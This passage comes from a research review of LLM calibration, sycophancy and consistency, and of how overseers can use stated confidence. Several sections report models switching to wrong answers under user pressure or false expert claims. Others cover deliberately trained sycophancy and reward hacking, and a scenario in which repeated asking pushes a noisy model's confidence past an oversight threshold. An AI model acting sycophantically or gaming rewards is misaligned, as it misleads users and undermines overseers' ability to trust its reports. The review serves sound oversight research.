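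The probe needs access to the model's internals and questions with known answers. Its training conversations used the same eight messages as its tests, so it might do worse against a user who argues differently. It also doesn't change the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't help a person who asks the model "How sure are you?"

### Whether models defend the answers they are surest of

A user who can't see inside a model might still learn something about its confidence from whether it keeps its answer after pushback. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* (2025) sets a modest standard, belief-consistency, under which a model should not, on average, change its answer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. Models that rarely change their answers and models that often do can both meet this standard.

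*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models against essentially the same standard. The two papers are so similar that they may report the same work, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. After a model answered a question, the researchers challenged it, for example by saying "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether it kept the answer. They separately measured its confidence in the original answer with a version of P(True). They then sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a bin's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept. A correlation of +1 means that this share rose with each higher bin, and −1 means that it fell.

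The questions came from four datasets: code output prediction, short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics. Scores differed greatly between datasets, which the averages do not show.

| Model | Average score | Lowest score on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.76 (GPQA) |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 (SimpleQA) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.22 (SimpleQA) |
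| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.40 (code) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | −0.17 (GPQA) |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | −0.47 (GPQA) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | −0.89 (SimpleQA) |

On SimpleQA, Llama was more likely to drop an answer the surer it seemed to be, but this result depends on the measure of confidence. When Pal and colleagues instead used agreement among 100 sampled answers, Llama's score on the same dataset was +0.64, which suggests it tended to keep the answers it was surer of.

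The score uses only ten bins, so a correlation below about 0.65 could easily arise by chance. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones could get +1.

### Whether better-calibrated models do better

Good calibration on isolated questions was a weak predictor of how a model would respond to a challenge. The rank correlation between calibration and the consistency score was 0.16 when confidence was measured with P(True) and 0.45 when it was measured by agreement among samples, though the second figure covers only the three open models. Accuracy was only a slightly better predictor, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.55.

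Pal and colleagues did find one strong link in a different task. They showed models part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They also collected the probabilities needed to calculate what each model should have concluded by Bayes' rule. The typical gap between the model's final probability and the calculated one ranged from about 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the final probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the initial one.

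In this task, better-calibrated models also followed Bayes' rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.96. But both scores use the model's final probability. A model whose final probabilities are far too extreme will usually do badly on both, so the correlation overstates how well a separate calibration test could predict whether a model follows Bayes' rule. In a third task, in which the models bet on forecasting questions, better calibration of token probabilities was associated with bets that matched the models' beliefs less well (correlations of −0.46 and −0.25).

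Whether a model keeps its right answers under pushback matters more to an overseer than whether it keeps its confident ones. All seven models kept right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-4o kept 77% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, averaged over the four datasets. GPT-4o mini, which had the best consistency score, kept 69% and 61%, the smallest difference of the seven.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have a much larger difference, 61% against 27%, but a lot of it comes from the mathematics questions. The model got only about 19 of 1,000 wrong and dropped all of those answers when challenged. Without that dataset, its difference is 18 points, about the same as GPT-4o's 19.

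GPT-4o's averages also show that a model backing down is only weak evidence that its answer was wrong. If an answer had an 80% chance of being right and the model drops it after a challenge that carries no information, the odds that it was right fall from 4 to $4 \times 23/40 = 2.3$, which is still about a 70% chance. If the model keeps the answer, the chance rises to about 84%.

### Separating sycophancy from a response to evidence

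Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to an opinion by changing who holds the opinion. A model states the probability of an outcome, such as how an unfinished negotiation will end, in three versions of the prompt. The first contains no opinion. In the second, a named third party believes that the outcome will happen, and in the third, the user does ("I believe").

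The change from the version with no opinion to the one with the third party's opinion shows how much the model responds to an opinion regardless of whose it is. Any further change when the opinion becomes the user's counts as sycophancy. The researchers measure both changes in log odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what a probability of 70% would become after the sycophantic change alone.

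| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra if it is the user's | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 77% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 71% |

Every model gave extra weight to the user's opinion, but the amount varied widely. The two Llama models shifted toward an opinion when the user held it, but not when a third party did. For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift appeared when a third party held the opinion. A study that compared only "no opinion" with "I believe" would have attributed the whole shift to sycophancy.

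The method treats the user and the stranger as equally good sources, which is debatable because a user asking about a negotiation may know more about it than the prompt reveals. On the other hand, Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one person's view may hint that the user shares it, in which case some sycophancy is counted as the third party's influence. The experiment also differs from pushback because the opinion comes with the question, before the model has answered, and the probabilities concern events and moral or cultural judgements rather than the model's own answers.

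The study also measures whether the user's opinion makes the model's reasoning worse. The researchers collect the model's probability for an outcome before it sees a piece of evidence, and its probabilities for that evidence if the outcome does or doesn't happen. From these they calculate the probability the model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compare it with the one the model states.

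On this measure, the user's opinion sometimes seemed to help. GPT-4o mini's typical error fell from 0.197 with no opinion to 0.184 with the user's. This happens because models often move too little in response to evidence. If Bayes' rule calls for 80% and a model has only reached 65%, a push from a user who expects the outcome will bring it closer to 80% without giving it a good reason to move. When the model had already gone too far, the push increased the error by 0.097 for GPT-4o mini and 0.032 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

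This second measure gives the opinion no weight as evidence, because the calculated belief is the same in all three versions of the prompt. It would therefore penalize a model for listening to a well-informed user. Only the comparison with the third party allows that the opinion may be evidence.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to follow Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning it on the most consistent of its own earlier probabilities cut the extra weight on the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12. But the weight on a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model became less sycophantic mostly by treating other people's opinions more like the user's. Its total shift towards the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

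### Asking for confidence during an argument

An overseer who asks for confidence may also change how the model behaves. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of their answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote the misleading arguments, which appealed to logic, credibility or emotion, or repeated the false claim. After each of four attempts, the researchers checked the model's answer with a prompt that did not become part of the conversation. They ran the experiment once without confidence ratings and once with the model also rating its confidence from 0 to 5.

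With the ratings, average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers had expected it to rise, since people who reflect on their attitudes tend to resist persuasion better. The table shows some of the larger changes when no extra persuasive tactics were used. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

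| Model | Questions | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Hate speech | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hate speech | 61% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hate speech | 5% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 9% | 45% |

Twelve out of 18 is weak evidence of a general rule, since a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 18 tosses about 12% of the time. There is stronger evidence that asking for confidence can greatly change resistance, in a direction that depends on the model. Resistance fell under every condition for Qwen 2.5 72B and rose on average on all three datasets for Llama 3.2 3B. The score also counts a question as resisted if the model got it wrong from the start, so a change in initial accuracy could look like a change in resistance.

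Pal and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar request. When they told three open models to add a percentage to their answers, the models became better at defending the answers they were more confident in, with confidence measured by agreement among samples. Llama's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.77, Gemma's from 0.58 to 0.83 and Mistral's from 0.69 to 0.82. When confidence was measured by P(True) instead, only Mistral's score improved. The two studies are compatible, because a model can abandon its answers more often overall while becoming better at keeping the ones it is more confident in.

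In conversations where the model eventually changed its answer, its confidence rating averaged 4.2 out of 5 at the start and fell each round until the change. Models that started less confident were also more likely to change their answers. An overseer could therefore treat falling confidence as a sign that a model is about to switch, although asking for the ratings may have made the switch more likely.

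Huang and colleagues also made some models much firmer. An instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60% to 95%, and fine-tuning raised it to 99%. However, every argument in the test favoured a wrong answer, so a model that rejected all arguments would get a perfect score even though it would also reject users' valid corrections.

### Training a model to agree

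Calibration on isolated questions may not reveal that training has made a model more sycophantic. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo then measured the calibration of the model's token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no user opinion in the prompt.

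Despite the paper's title, calibration didn't collapse. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a version trained on ordinary trivia questions, and 0.103 for the sycophantic version, which was trained to agree. The difference of 0.006 between the sycophantic version and the original could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$). Sahoo argues that the harm persisted after a standard correction, which left the sycophantic version with an ECE of 0.042 and the trivia version with 0.037. But the same correction left the original model at 0.060, so the sycophantic version was better calibrated than the original.

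The training may have been too weak to change much. In a check before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo expects longer training to have a larger effect. The experiment also tested the model on isolated questions, where sycophancy is least likely to show. A model could learn to give in to users and still answer such questions with the same answers and confidence as before. Detecting this would require taking the same measurements before and after a user objects.

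### Newer models and claims of expertise

Newer models are much harder to mislead with a bare claim. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once neutrally and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. For a medical question, the user might claim to be an experienced physician who is confident that option B is correct. GPT-5 adopted the wrong answer 4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so no more than 11% of the time. The rate was 80% for the older GPT-4 and 94% for the tiny Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

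The study also recorded token probabilities. When the prompt included the false claim, GPT-4's probability for the right answer fell by 0.51 on average and its probability for the claimed answer rose by 0.69. Its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. The false claim therefore changed GPT-4's token probabilities as well as its reply, so a confidence score based on those probabilities would also have been high for the wrong answer.

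A model can be right to follow an expert. Suppose it is 72% sure of option A and divides the rest equally among the other three. A physician who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors fall equally on the other options, says B. By Bayes' rule, B then has a 74% chance of being right and A only 21%. Celebi and colleagues attach only false claims, so their test counts every such update as a failure. GPT-5's low rate may mean that it gives little weight to credentials that anyone can type, which is sensible in a public chatbot but less so in a hospital where the user really is a physician.

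The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may behave differently. The studies also use different measures, since the 4% for GPT-5 counts changed answers, whereas the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a shift in stated probabilities. Counting changed answers can miss large changes in confidence. In the Babbage example, such a count would have shown complete resistance, although the model's stated confidence halved.

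## Consistency as a check where the right answers are unknown

To measure calibration, researchers compare a model's confidence with outcomes, so they need questions with known answers. They can test consistency on questions that nobody can answer yet by comparing the model's replies with one another. If a model gives an event a 60% chance when asked one way and 80% when the question is reworded, at least one of the figures is wrong, whatever happens.

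### Rules that people can verify

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a method for testing models whose answers people can't grade. Each check uses a rule about how the true answers to related questions must fit together. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second forecast is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

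Fluri and colleagues started with chess, where programs already play far better than people. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. They generated 200,000 such positions and had the chess engine Leela Chess Zero evaluate each one and seven rotated or mirrored versions, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 0.6% of cases, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25. A beginner can see that such evaluations conflict without knowing which is right. With a stronger version of the engine, a search designed to find conflicts found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random questions may be too reassuring.

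Language models were much less consistent when they forecast events. GPT-4's forecasts for paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of 104 cases. Fluri and colleagues repeated the identical question and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of these large differences.

A model that fails a consistency check must have made an error, but a model can pass and still give wrong answers, as the invented overconfident model shows.

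### The arbitrage measure

Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 60% and "not A" a probability of 50%. Exactly one of them will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The Dutch book argument treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays \$1 if its event happens. A bettor who sells the model both tickets collects \$1.10 and pays out \$1, for a profit of 10 cents whether or not A happens.

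Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different market to put all their checks on one scale. A trader who moves a ticket's price from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. Suppose the trader moves the price of A to $t$ and the price of "not A" to $1-t$, so that they total 100%. The trader's profit is then

$$\ln\frac{t^2}{0.6\times 0.5}\ \text{ if A happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{(1-t)^2}{0.4\times 0.5}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

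A higher $t$ raises one profit and lowers the other, so the guaranteed profit is highest when they are equal. This happens at about $t = 0.55$, where the trader earns 0.010 either way, just enough to count as a violation. The logarithms give more weight to conflicts near 0% or 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by 10 points, but they score 0.057.

The trader's prices of 55% and 45% are also better forecasts than the original pair. The sum of their squared errors is 0.405 instead of 0.410 if A happens, and 0.605 instead of 0.610 if it doesn't. Inconsistency therefore always reduces accuracy, but the guaranteed improvement here is only 0.0025 per forecast, compared with a score of 0.25 for always answering 50%. Consistency can be a good guide to accuracy only if inconsistent models also tend to make other mistakes.

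### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested this in 2024 with eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared each forecaster's arbitrage scores on ten checks with its Brier score on questions with known outcomes, taken from prediction markets and news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with more violations were less accurate.

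| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) and P(not A) total 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) is within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was the best indicator of accuracy. The paraphrase check, which tests robustness to rewording, was a moderate indicator on market questions and nearly useless on news questions. Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test predicted its forecasting accuracy about as well as the paraphrase check did on market questions (a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score)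 and better on news questions (0.38).

The agreement was closer in a 2026 study of 15 models, *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Each model estimated the chances of 14 overlapping events for a stock's return on the next day, such as a rise of more than one standard deviation. The researchers calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, using all the events at once. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A bettor could also make 20 cents per dollar from a model whose probabilities for an event and its opposite total 140%. The models' ranking by profit had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score.

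The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, because daily stock returns are hard to predict. The most consistent model was therefore only slightly more accurate than the others. Consistency also depended on the prompt. Adding irrelevant details could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times as exploitable, so one test can't establish how consistent a model will be in other settings.

Results also depend on how demanding the checks are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, which test whether probabilities are consistent when some outcomes exclude each other and when some outcomes imply others. Both checks compare outcomes of the same event, so a model that sees those outcomes together can pass with simple arithmetic.

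### An experiment with philosophical critiques

Researchers can eventually check forecasts against outcomes, but many philosophical questions may never have an agreed answer. Researchers disagree about whether insects are conscious, for example, but they can agree that a model should give similar replies to two wordings of the question. Caspar Oesterheld hopes to use such consistency to measure competence in philosophy, and perhaps eventually to train for it. He described a preliminary experiment in a post that a colleague shared on LessWrong in 2026.

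Models rated critiques from a dataset that also allowed Oesterheld to score how well they ranked the critiques. He approved 398 rewrites that changed a critique's wording slightly, and sampled 20 to 40 ratings of each version. If a critique and its rewrite have average ratings $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ over $n$ samples each, with sample variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, the measure of inconsistency is

$$\frac{(\bar x-\bar y)^2 - (s_x^2+s_y^2)/n}{\text{variance of the model's ratings across the dataset}},$$

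averaged over the rewrites. Subtracting the second term in the numerator corrects for random variation. The denominator prevents a model from doing well just by giving every critique nearly the same rating, a problem that Xia and colleagues' robustness score doesn't address. Oesterheld notes that it creates another problem, since a model can increase its variance by giving many ratings of 0 and 1.

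Across 32 models, leaving out the extremely inconsistent Qwen3-30B, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with errors in ranking ($p = 0.03$). Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

Oesterheld considers a comparison within a single model more important, because choosing a prompt for its consistency is a crude form of training. For GPT-5 Nano, he tried 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature and found a correlation of 0.24 ($p = 0.01$). For Claude Haiku 3, with 105 combinations, it was only 0.03. Noise in both measures probably lowers these correlations. Even so, a correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in GPT-5 Nano's ranking errors, too little to identify the best prompt with any confidence.

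### Consistent models that repeat medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models apply the same concept when they write something and when they judge it. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve the edited question. If it picks another option, its two uses of the concept conflict, and the researchers can see this without knowing the right answer. They ran 12 such tests on ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts. A score of 0 meant chance-level agreement, and 1 meant perfect agreement.

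They then compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, such as leaving out a safety warning. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. The regression coefficient on consistency was 1.116 in log odds ($p = 0.036$). By that estimate, if a model with a consistency of 0.5 repeats 30% of the mistakes, a model with a consistency of 0.8 should repeat about 37%.

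This comparison covers only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell to 0.147, with $p = 0.66$). The association also became much weaker without one of the 12 tests, which concerns answers supported by incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that some models may tend to approve whatever they read. Such a model would agree with its own output and also let mistakes through.

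The study gives a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a second opinion. A model that hasn't learned that a symptom requires urgent care can leave out the warning and then fail to detect the omission when it checks its answer. However, the study measured judgements rather than stated confidence, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

### Training models to be consistent

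Training for consistency can reward useless answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase and negation checks.

Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. Large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, although that is only five more cases out of 104. Paleka and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's prices from their arbitrage calculation. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

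Consistency training has worked better against sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer ordinary questions. They then added a user's preference for a wrong answer to each question and trained the model to give its original reply. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer before and after training, and its accuracy on the same test (MMLU) when the user made no suggestion.

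| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% → 62% | 61% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% → 80% | 77% → 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% → 74% | 66% → 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% → 80% | 81% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% → 89% | 90% → 89% |

The training made all five models less sycophantic with little effect on accuracy. But the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that ignored users altogether would also do well, as it would in Huang and colleagues' persuasion tests. Irpan and colleagues recognize that models may learn to ignore too much. They didn't measure stated confidence.

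This training copies the model's original replies, including any errors. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined this danger with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Seven kinds of consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. The method in the table above increased it by an average of 10 points, though the results varied so much that this could be chance. A related method, which makes the model's internal activity match instead of its words, increased it by 19 points.

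The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that the effects differed because sycophancy was the more stable behaviour to begin with. Making replies more alike strengthened sycophancy, which already followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, but disrupted reward hacking, which took many forms.

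Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually behave well when the user expresses no opinion, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 20 points on average in base models but had almost no effect on versions already trained to follow instructions.

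### Training models to be calibrated

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state calibrated confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty. If the outcome is $Y$ (1 or 0) and the model states confidence $q$, the reward is $Y - (q-Y)^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

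$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by stating $q = p$ and choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward for correctness is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

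| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration became excellent on the familiar questions in HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved on new questions from other datasets, but remained poor there.

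The training also made confidence in rival answers more coherent. When the model gave several different answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 100%, as they should if only one can be right. On other datasets the totals were often above 100%, but closer to it than after ordinary training.

Damani and colleagues also had the calibrated model assess the same answer several times, and its confidence usually varied little. They report that their training reduces this variation, but on HotpotQA the model with ordinary training can't have had much variation to reduce. It was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence would then barely change between repeats. The calibrated model gives different confidences to different answers, so its confidence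 in the same answer also has more room to vary between repeats.

Training a model to forecast accurately can also improve its consistency, though not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports Qwen3-8B's scores on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The average arbitrage violation fell by 15% overall and from 0.030 to 0.020 for paraphrases, but results on the negation check got worse. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which reviews research on training for coherence, this training did not directly target consistency.

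### Training for both at once

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can gain both accuracy and consistency. GPT-5.1 first made forecasts using web search. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts in the group, along with GPT-5.1's reasons, and produced new probabilities. Its training penalized bad Brier scores, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts. The researchers compared the trained model with simpler methods on 1,587 later questions. In the table, violations are cases in which the probabilities of all possible outcomes don't add up to 100%.

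| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accuracy and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Using a language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Standard recalibration (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +28% |

Two of the methods achieved perfect consistency, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. Yuan and colleagues explain why with an election example. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest consistent forecast is 45% for both. If the right figures are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they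 are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate.

The written reasons helped the trained model decide which forecast to change. Without them, the same training improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, about as much as moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent probabilities. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining the evidence behind related forecasts, rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

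Recalibration made the forecasts less consistent because it adjusts each one separately. Suppose events happen less often than a model predicts, and a correction halves the odds of every forecast. If the model gives 70% to an event and 30% to its opposite, the corrected figures are 54% and 18%, which add up to 72% instead of 100%.

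## Which property matters more for scalable oversight

Suppose an overseer accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 80% or more and sends the rest to a reviewer. A review costs \$1 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs \$5, so 80% is the right threshold for a calibrated model. The invented noisy model has a 70% chance of being right on each question and states 60% or 80% at random. If the overseer asks once for its confidence in each of 1,000 answers, 500 are accepted, and 150 of those are wrong.

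If the overseer asks three times and keeps the highest figure, an answer fails only when all three figures are 60%, which happens one time in eight. So 875 of the 1,000 answers pass, and about 262 of those are wrong. For the invented overconfident model, which always states 95% and is right 60% of the time, all 1,000 answers pass and 400 are wrong.

| Model and method | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Total cost |
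|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, asked once | 500 | 150 | \$1,250 |
| Noisy, highest of three | 875 | 262 | \$1,440 |
| Noisy, average of three | 125 | 38 | \$1,060 |
| Overconfident | 1,000 | 400 | \$2,000 |

The cheapest policy for both models is to review everything, at \$1,000, because no answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. Overconfidence costs more than noise here, but partly because the overconfident model is also less accurate. If it were right 70% of the time, it would cost \$1,500. The noisy model would do nearly as much damage if someone who wanted an answer approved could keep asking until its stated confidence reached 80%. Every answer would eventually pass, after two attempts on average, and 300 would be wrong.

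### An argument for consistency

The case for putting consistency first can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises. Its central idea comes from Fluri and colleagues, who propose testing whether decisions are consistent when people can't evaluate whether they are correct.

1. The answers that matter most in scalable oversight are ones the overseer can't check.
2. Researchers can measure calibration only on answers that someone can check.
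3. Nobody knows how well calibration on those answers carries over to the others.
4. Overseers can test consistency even on answers they can't check.

The conclusion is that overseers should judge confidence by its consistency when the stakes are highest.

People disagree about how many important answers people can't check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this with a sceptical commenter on his LessWrong post *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The commenter thought there would be few decisions, if any, that people could never get right, because AI could summarize the arguments on both sides or guide people through simpler subquestions. Christiano also put most of his hopes in such methods but expected them to be inadequate in some cases.

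Researchers can also measure calibration on some questions that overseers can't answer reliably. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) is to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote. People got only 60% right, but the researchers knew the answers from the bloggers' own profiles. Researchers can check a model's confidence against answers like these, but they can't do so for questions whose answers nobody knows.

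The claim that overseers can test consistency anywhere is mostly right. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on bail decisions, on which people may disagree even when they know all the facts. The model sometimes granted bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. However, proving that a model has no such inconsistencies is usually impractical.

### Whether calibration carries over

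Studies of transfer mostly compare easy questions with hard ones, because researchers need to know the answers to both. The life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues varies the difficulty of one kind of question. When models had to guess an age at death to within 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence and had a 92.0% chance of being right. When they had to be within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence and had a 9.6% chance of being right. Their chance of being right fell by 82 percentage points, while their confidence fell by 46.

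An overseer who had checked only the easier guesses would think the models' confidence was about 12 points too low. Adding 12 points to every figure would then increase the error on the harder guesses from 25 points to 37.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully follows difficulty and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. However, anyone can see that a question with a one-year margin is harder than one with a 20-year margin. A model may find it harder to tell that a legal question or a proof is beyond it.

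Training a model to be calibrated doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics using Damani and colleagues' reward, which includes a Brier penalty. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

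Their explanation is that models rarely try low figures during training. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. In a simplified version of the training, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states figure $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that figure, and $J$ the model's average reward. The push towards figure $i$ is then

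$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%, but the push towards 30% is only 0.004. If the model stated each figure half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. If the model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, this stage trains it to state 80% confidence in its right answers and 30% in its wrong ones. Adding the stage reduced calibration error with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, over 16 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. But setting the training targets requires known answers.

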